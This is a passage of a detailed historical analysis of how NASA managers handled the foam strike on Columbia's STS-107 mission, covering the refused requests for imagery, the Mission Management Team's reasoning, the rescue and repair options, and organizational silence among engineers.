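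It is hard to see how the engineers could have passed this test. To demonstrate a need, they had to show that the foam had probably done dangerous damage. That depended on where it had hit and how much material it had removed, which they could not know without pictures. Roe's deputy, Trish Petite, advised waiting for the analysis before asking for pictures, but the analysis was uncertain because the engineers had no pictures. Their uncertainty should have been the main argument for taking pictures, but under this test it weakened their case.

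The test also required these engineers to show that the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA normally required engineers to show that it was safe. A more sensible test would have weighed the drawbacks of taking pictures against the harm if the engineers' assumptions were wrong. The team's Boeing analysts made a similar argument when Schomburg asked why they wanted pictures. They compared the strike to being hit by a large cooler moving at 500 miles an hour. When he pressed them, they said that if something went terribly wrong, NASA would at least know what had happened.

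Rocha was angry about the refusal, and after the meeting on January 22 he wrote an e-mail calling it "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)". He warned that severe damage in the worst location could present "potentially grave hazards", and quoted the NASA safety posters that said, "If it's not safe, say so". "Yes, it's that serious," he added. He printed the e-mail and showed it to a colleague, but did not send it. He told the Board that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command, and that having raised the matter with Shack, he would defer to management.

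Rocha also did not speak up at a meeting two days later. A lecture on HSTalks quotes his explanation to ABC News: "I just couldn't do it." Ham was at least two levels above him. Rocha later used the episode to teach others at NASA, in a 2011 talk titled *Accident Case Study of Organizational Silence & Communication Breakdown*.

On January 23, Barbara Conte of Mission Operations offered to pursue the pictures through her own directorate. This could have moved the request into official channels, but Rocha declined. He thought that program managers would still have to support it, and that he could not change their minds without definitive data. Conte and a colleague still raised his concern with Leroy Cain, the flight director for re-entry. Cain checked with Engelauf and wrote that he considered it "a dead issue". The Debris Assessment Team discussed adding a slide about pictures to its final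 briefing, then dropped the idea.

NASA had one more chance to get pictures on January 29, three days before the planned landing. Michael Card, a safety manager at NASA headquarters, told William Readdy, the associate administrator for space flight, about an offer of help from the Defense Department. Wald and Schwartz wrote that a top headquarters official turned down such an offer. According to a memorandum by Readdy that the Board cites, however, he accepted it, but only on a low-priority, "not-to-interfere" basis, because Ham's team had already decided that the strike was not a safety-of-flight issue. Either way, the military took no pictures.

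### Poor pictures and lost time

Ham and other managers gave several reasons for not pursuing pictures, including that any damaged areas would be very small and that past pictures had not been very sharp. But the Board found no evidence that anyone at NASA, United Space Alliance or Boeing had asked how good the pictures would be, or how difficult and costly they would be to take. It also found that nobody in the mission's operational chain of command had the security clearance needed to know what the equipment could do.

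Hale's clearance weakens this excuse. He was a senior manager who could have discussed the matter with the military, and he was already trying to arrange the pictures when Ham stopped him. The journalist Tim Furniss reported that NASA agreed after the accident to have shuttles routinely photographed in orbit, so it evidently came to think the pictures were worth having.

Ham was also concerned about the schedule. The crew would have had to turn Columbia to bring the wing into view, and some science experiments would have had to stop in the meantime. The interruption mattered on a mission devoted to science, but much less than the possible loss of the crew. The schedule was a good reason to forgo the pictures only if the danger was negligible, and the pictures were meant to help determine whether it was.

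The remaining reason for not getting pictures was that they would make no difference. According to personal notes obtained by the Board, Ham said "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it". Schomburg told Rocha much the same about severe tile damage. If they were right, pictures could not have helped save the crew.

### Whether anyone could have saved the crew

Several NASA officials repeated this claim after the accident, so the Board told NASA to test it. NASA's resulting *STS-107 In-Flight Options Assessment* (2003) examined a repair by Columbia's crew and a rescue by Atlantis. Under the Board's generous ground rules, NASA was to assume that it had recognized the damage early and decided quickly to act, without regard to risk.

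The main limit on how long the crew could stay in orbit was Columbia's supply of lithium hydroxide canisters, which removed the carbon dioxide they breathed out. The astronauts could have made the canisters last until the morning of February 15, two weeks after the planned landing, by limiting their activity. Oxygen would have lasted about a day longer.

For the repair, NASA assumed a six-inch hole in panel 8, much smaller than the one foam made in the later test. Two astronauts would have gone outside, stuffed a bag of metal tools and scraps into the hole, and then added water containers, filled them through a hose and left them to freeze. The ice and metal were meant to delay the hot gas long enough for the orbiter to descend to 34,000 feet, where the crew would bail out. The engineers could not show that this would work and thought the chance of success was low. The Board reported the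 option as "high risk".

The rescue looked more promising. On January 19, Atlantis was 41 days from its scheduled launch, with its engines installed and its boosters already attached to a fuel tank. By working around the clock, NASA could have had it ready by February 10 without skipping any necessary tests. It would have carried four astronauts and flown close to Columbia, whose crew would have crossed over in spacesuits. All eleven would then have returned on Atlantis.

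NASA called this a "best-case" analysis with very little margin. The rescue depended on trouble-free preparations and on NASA being willing to launch Atlantis with the same kind of foam ramp that had just damaged Columbia. Bipod foam had come off on at least two of the previous three flights, and nobody had usable pictures from the other. Spaceflight Now described the rescue as only marginally better than the repair, while the Board thought the rescue was considerably more likely to succeed. Neither assessment supports the claim that nothing could have been tried. Gehman, the Board's chairman, told Congress it was "inconceivable" that NASA would have done nothing if it had known.

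NASA objected that the rescue scenario was unrealistic, partly because, according to The Washington Times (2003), nobody suspected a hole in the wing until about February 7, when investigators examined January 17 images that showed debris drifting away from the shuttle. This is a fair response to the claim that managers knowingly passed up a rescue, but it does little to defend the decision on pictures, because NASA didn't know about the hole partly because it chose not to look.

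The Board concluded that a rescue was conceivable only if managers had established beyond doubt, before Flight Day 7, that the damage was potentially catastrophic. Ham stopped the requests on Flight Day 7, January 22, so it was already too late to meet that condition even if the military had gone ahead.

The January 21 requests also came too late for a rescue by Atlantis. In its main timeline, NASA assumed that managers would ask for pictures on January 18, that the pictures would be inconclusive, and that astronauts would find the damage on a spacewalk on January 20. Starting on January 21 would have moved the spacewalk to January 23. With the same preparation time, Atlantis would have been ready around February 13, a day after the last launch date NASA listed as workable. The crew would also have used more of the canisters before starting to conserve them.

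Page's request was therefore the only one that came early enough, and Hale did not act on it for five days.

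## How the Mission Management Team reached its verdict, and why

The shuttle program's rules called for the Mission Management Team to meet every day of a flight, but Ham's team met five times in 16 days. It met only once between January 17, when analysts noticed the foam strike, and the morning of January 22, when Ham stopped the effort to get pictures. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board dates the five meetings January 17, 21, 24, 27 and 31, but NASA's transcript dates the last one January 30. The transcript is probably right, because Ham ended the meeting on the 27th by calling the next one for Thursday, which was the 30th.

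Ham defended the schedule at a press briefing on July 22, 2003, and her answers appear in NASA's *Press Roundtable STS-107 Mission Management* (2003). She said the team could assemble within two hours if necessary and had met five and seven times on two similar science missions in 1998. So Ham did not start the practice, but managers had evidently been disregarding the rule for years.

### What the team discussed

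The first meeting began at 7:50 a.m. Houston time on January 17, about 40 minutes before anyone saw the strike. In NASA's transcript, *STS-107 Mission Management Team Telecon* (2003), Hale reports that everyone at Kennedy is "all smiles". Ham set the next meeting for Tuesday, after the holiday weekend.

On January 21 the team spent most of its time on a leaking water separator in Spacehab, the laboratory module in Columbia's cargo bay. One unit had flooded and the other had apparently short-circuited, and Ham wanted a special meeting before anyone turned the power back on. She then raised the debris herself. Don McCormack, chief manager of the Mission Evaluation Room, told her that engineers were analyzing the strike and looking at what could be done about any damage. According to NASA's transcript, Ham replied, "I don't think there is much we can do," and said the strike was therefore "not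 really a factor during the flight". She was more interested in whether NASA had good reasons to keep flying after earlier foam losses.

Later in the meeting, Austin said his office was making a quick damage estimate by assuming the foam was the same size as the piece from STS-112. He called this a kind of worst case. But even the smaller of Boeing's two estimates for the piece that hit Columbia was more than three times the volume of the STS-112 piece. Nobody corrected him, although the engineers used larger sizes in their own analysis.

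The team reached its verdict at its January 24 meeting. Before discussing the foam, it spent a long time on Columbia's landing weight, which would exceed the certified limit of 233,000 pounds by less than half a percent. Ham asked which temperatures the engineers had checked and whether anyone had looked at the main engine nozzles. Nobody could tell her about the nozzles, so she kept the question open and asked for an answer by Monday. The team also agreed that exceeding the limit would require a formal waiver.

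McCormack then summarized the engineers' 7 a.m. briefing without showing their charts. NASA's *Mission Management Team Meeting* (2003) records him saying that one case was unfinished and that he was "jumping to the conclusion". He said the foam might have caused significant tile damage, but the thermal analysis did not indicate a burn-through. There was "a lot of uncertainty", he said, about the size of the debris, where it had hit and at what angle. He had just begun to say that something was difficult when Ham spoke. She asked whether "no burn-through" meant no catastrophic damage, and whether heating damage would only mean replacing a tile. McCormack said it might affect repairs, but he did not see a safety-of-flight issue "yet in anything that we've looked at". Ham restated this as no safety-of-flight issue and "no issue for this mission".

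McCormack mentioned the RCC only in passing, saying that engineers saw no problem there "other than possible coating damage or something". Managers could not have known from this remark that the engineers' formula had predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees, or that the engineers had discounted the prediction based on extrapolation from test data and their own judgment.

When McCormack repeated that the tile damage could be significant, Ham asked what he meant. He said Columbia could lose an entire tile. "Would be a turn around issue only?" she asked, and he answered, "Right." Schomburg then gave his opinion from the back of the room, but people listening by phone could not hear him. Ham told them that Schomburg did not expect a burn-through, asked for questions, and moved on to the temperature in Spacehab. She later signed official minutes that did not mention the strike.

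At the press briefing, a reporter suggested that Ham had cut McCormack off and was looking for reassurance. She answered that she had been repeating his points so that everyone in the room could understand them. That is reasonable for a chair to do, but her versions left out his qualifications, including the word "yet" and the uncertainty about where the foam had hit.

On January 27, McCormack reported that engineers had finished the last case, a hit on the landing gear door, and did not predict a burn-through. Ham later said this was when she became comfortable that the foam was not a problem for the mission. Nobody discussed damage to the wing at the final meeting. NASA's transcript shows the team discussing Columbia being 11 pounds over the weight that some engineers had analyzed, and arranging to fly the crew's film of the fuel tank to Houston soon after landing.

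### How the strike came to seem familiar

NASA and its contractors initially classified the strike as out-of-family. Over the next week, people increasingly described it as something they had seen before:

| Date | Who | Description of the strike |
|---|---|---|
| January 17 | A deputy engineering manager at United Space Alliance | "Out-of-family" |
| January 17 | Mission Evaluation Room staff, in shift notes | If it was foam, "it shouldn't be a problem" |
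| January 20 | A Mission Evaluation Room manager | Debris similar in size to that of STS-112 |
| January 22 | Mark Erminger, a safety official at Johnson | "In-family", as others had told him |
| January 23 | Steve Stich, a flight director | A phenomenon seen "on several other flights" |
| January 24 | Ham | Similar to "what we have had on other flights" |

The engineers did not brief their results until January 24, so their analysis cannot explain the change. Their preliminary Crater results, from the first weekend, had suggested the opposite. The comparison with STS-112 was also weak. A similar piece of foam had come off a similar place on that flight, but it hit a booster, so it was not evidence that a wing would survive.

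The Board traced part of the change to the Flight Readiness Review for STS-113, less than three months earlier. Managers at that review had agreed to keep flying despite foam loss, and many of the same people were now judging the strike on Columbia. Calling the strike dangerous would have contradicted their own decision.

NASA gave the crew the same reassurance. At 11:13 p.m. on January 23, Stich e-mailed Columbia's commander, Rick Husband, and its pilot, William McCool. He told them that the strike was "not even worth mentioning" except that a reporter might ask about it, and that there was "absolutely no concern for entry". The engineers did not present their findings until nearly eight hours later. Engelauf told Ham's team about the message the next morning, before McCormack discussed the analysis.

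At the press briefing, Engelauf acknowledged that NASA would probably not have told the crew about the strike if journalists had not known about it. He said that astronauts are busy and that the information would not have changed anything they did. His explanation makes sense if the strike was harmless, but NASA had not finished working out whether it was.

### What managers knew on January 22

Managers did not necessarily think that foam was always harmless. About an hour after the request for pictures was canceled, Ham e-mailed Austin and Roe to ask whether they could say that foam was too light to cause any safety-of-flight damage. Roe doubted that they could make "such a generic statement" and forwarded the question to Schomburg.

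Schomburg answered no. Pieces of foam as large as this one had hit orbiters two or three times before and left gouges about an inch deep or less, and he expected similar damage this time. He also wrote that a large enough piece could remove so much tile that hot gas would burn through the orbiter's skin, destroying the vehicle and killing the crew. He thought this could happen at 200 to 400 of the 23,000 tile locations on the underside.

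Austin's reply to Ham that afternoon began with "NO". He explained that the program had never been able to rule out a catastrophe from debris, and listed the wing spar, the seal of the landing gear door and the RCC panels among the most critical areas.

By Schomburg's count, only one or two tile locations in a hundred were that dangerous. But the foam had hit the left wing, somewhere near the areas on Austin's list, so the odds for a random spot didn't apply. A 1990 study by the engineers Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback, which the Board cites, had found that about 15 percent of the tile area accounted for 85 percent of the risk from losing tiles. The location of the hit was therefore crucial, and managers had just given up their best chance of finding it.

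Managers relied heavily on Schomburg, who had visited Ham's office that week. Ham said he told her that even in the worst case a layer of tile would remain. At the January 24 meeting, McCormack told her that an entire tile could be missing, and nobody asked whether he or Schomburg was right.

The Board criticized managers for treating a tile expert as an authority on the whole heat shield, even though the foam might have hit the RCC. The criticism is fair, but an RCC specialist might not have changed the outcome. On January 17, Mike Gordon, the manager responsible for the RCC, had agreed with Stoner that the debris looked too small to be a serious threat. Managers needed someone to ask what evidence supported either opinion.

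### The burden of proof

One explanation for the verdict is that managers reversed the burden of proof, as they had with the pictures, and accepted that Columbia was safe because engineers had not shown that it was in danger. The transcripts support this, because the same managers kept the normal burden of proof for other problems. They would not accept a landing a few hundred pounds over the weight limit until engineers had shown that it was safe, and Ham would not let anyone restore power to a faulty water separator without a meeting.

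The difference may be partly procedural. The landing weight had a certified limit that Columbia would plainly exceed, so somebody had to sign a waiver. The specification had once set a clear limit for debris too, but after two decades of violations, exceeding it no longer triggered any such process during a flight.

### Schedule pressure

Another explanation is the launch schedule. NASA had promised to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on February 19, 2004. Meeting that date required 10 shuttle flights in less than 16 months. NASA headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to it. By December 2002, the program's estimate for the launch had slipped to between March 19 and April 19, but the official target stayed the same.

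The next flight, STS-114, was a space station mission, unlike Columbia's. NASA planned to launch it around March 1, and Ham had a leading role in preparing it. If managers had concluded that foam was a serious, unresolved problem, they would have had to delay that launch.

The Board concluded that Ham was thinking mostly about STS-114 when she asked about the foam. After the January 21 meeting, McCormack sent her the slides from the STS-113 review with the comment "it kinda says that it will probably be all right". She forwarded them to Dittemore, writing, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". The next day she told Dittemore that she had asked Smelser, who had presented those slides, to address the issue at a review the following Tuesday. She wanted Smelser to be "thinking hard about this now", even though he would have no new data.

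Ham gave a different explanation in July. She said she had hoped to find an analysis showing that even the largest piece of bipod foam could not hurt an orbiter, which would have meant Columbia was safe too. Her e-mail about the foam's density fits this account. But by the afternoon of January 22, she knew that the old rationale was poor and that Austin would not support a general claim that foam was harmless. That left only the analysis of the strike itself, as she acknowledged at the briefing. This gave her even more reason to make sure that analysis was sound, but two days later she accepted an oral summary of it.

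Engelauf said that the schedule was not a factor, and the Board wrote only that it "may have begun to influence" decisions. The schedule probably helps explain why Ham kept asking about earlier and later flights. It explains less well why managers thought Columbia was safe, since losing an orbiter would have ruined the schedule. A better explanation is their long experience of foam strikes that led to nothing worse than repairs.

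### Engineers who kept quiet

Members of the Debris Assessment Team told the Board they had feared ridicule from colleagues and managers if they pressed their concerns. Their fear had some basis. On January 23, the team's Boeing analysts asked Schomburg why they were working so hard if the program had already decided the damage was minor. He replied that they were new and would learn from the exercise.

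The managers at the July briefing disagreed with this description of NASA. Cain described a culture of open communication in which people spoke up about problems. When a reporter asked how they would know if others were afraid, Engelauf said that he had looked into some worried e-mails among flight controllers by speaking to their managers. He had not asked the flight controllers themselves because he thought it would do little good if they really felt threatened, but frightened employees might not have told their own managers either.

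Ham pointed out that Rocha and Madera, who led the Debris Assessment Team, had both attended or listened in on her meetings and never mentioned pictures. But she ran the meetings and did not ask either of them about pictures.

Carlisle Campbell, a landing gear engineer at Johnson, was not satisfied with the verdict either. On January 27 he asked Bob Daugherty, a specialist at NASA's Langley Research Center, what he thought of it. They worried that hot gas might get into the wheel well and flatten two tires, or keep the landing gear from coming down. Daugherty thought the crew should bail out rather than attempt a belly landing. The next day he asked Campbell whether people were just "crossing their fingers and hoping for the best".

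The two engineers arranged for simulated landings at another NASA center. They planned to run the simulations after hours, because Ham's team had not requested the work and astronauts were using the simulator. The results suggested that the crew could survive a landing with two flat tires, though losing both tires would be a very serious malfunction. Daugherty sent the favorable results to a wide group that included Rocha, but shared the worst ones only with his own managers and a few engineers at Johnson. None of these concerns reached Ham's team.

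These e-mails show that some engineers who knew the orbiter well still had doubts after the official verdict, and that NASA had no reliable way to get those doubts to the people in charge. But Daugherty and Campbell were not predicting that Columbia would break up, and by January 27 it was too late for the rescue that NASA later studied.

### The safety staff

NASA had safety staff whose job was to raise such doubts. Ham called on their representative, Scott Johnson, at the end of all five meetings, and each time he had nothing to add. On January 24 he did ask whether landing overweight would use up some of the orbiter's safety margin, but nobody asked that kind of question about the foam.

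Other safety officials deferred to the shuttle program. In October, Bryan O'Connor, NASA's associate administrator for safety, had questioned the rationale for flying with foam loss. But when a colleague raised the possibility of getting pictures of Columbia, O'Connor said he would leave the matter to shuttle managers. A contractor's safety representative worked with the Debris Assessment Team but agreed with its analysis. Safety staff in the Mission Evaluation Room mentioned the strike only twice in their log during the flight.

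### Who was responsible

Ham told reporters she was accountable as leader of the team, but added, "I don't believe anyone is at fault for this." She said her team did not have the tools or expertise to analyze foam damage, so it had to trust the people who did. Engelauf thought NASA had simply gotten "the wrong answer on the analysis". Asked what she would change, Ham said NASA should have studied the foam properly after STS-112.

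The best evidence for this defense is that the engineers reached the same verdict. On January 27, Doug Drewry, an engineering manager at Johnson, called Rocha and several others to his office and asked whether they all agreed there was no safety-of-flight issue. They did, although most of the structural engineers at Johnson still wanted pictures. If Ham had asked the same question, she would presumably have gotten the same answer.

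Ham could have asked better questions without being an expert. If she had asked how large the pieces of foam in Crater's tests were, someone could have told her that the piece that hit Columbia was hundreds of times larger. She had asked similar questions about the landing weight. The Board held that managers had a duty to seek out engineers' concerns, and that they failed to hear those concerns partly because they did not ask.

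The Board also wrote that individuals are responsible for their actions, but that NASA could not solve its problems just by replacing people. Much of the record supports this. Ham did not create the habit of skipping meetings or the belief that foam was a maintenance problem. A different chair would have heard the same summary from McCormack, but might have asked to see the charts.
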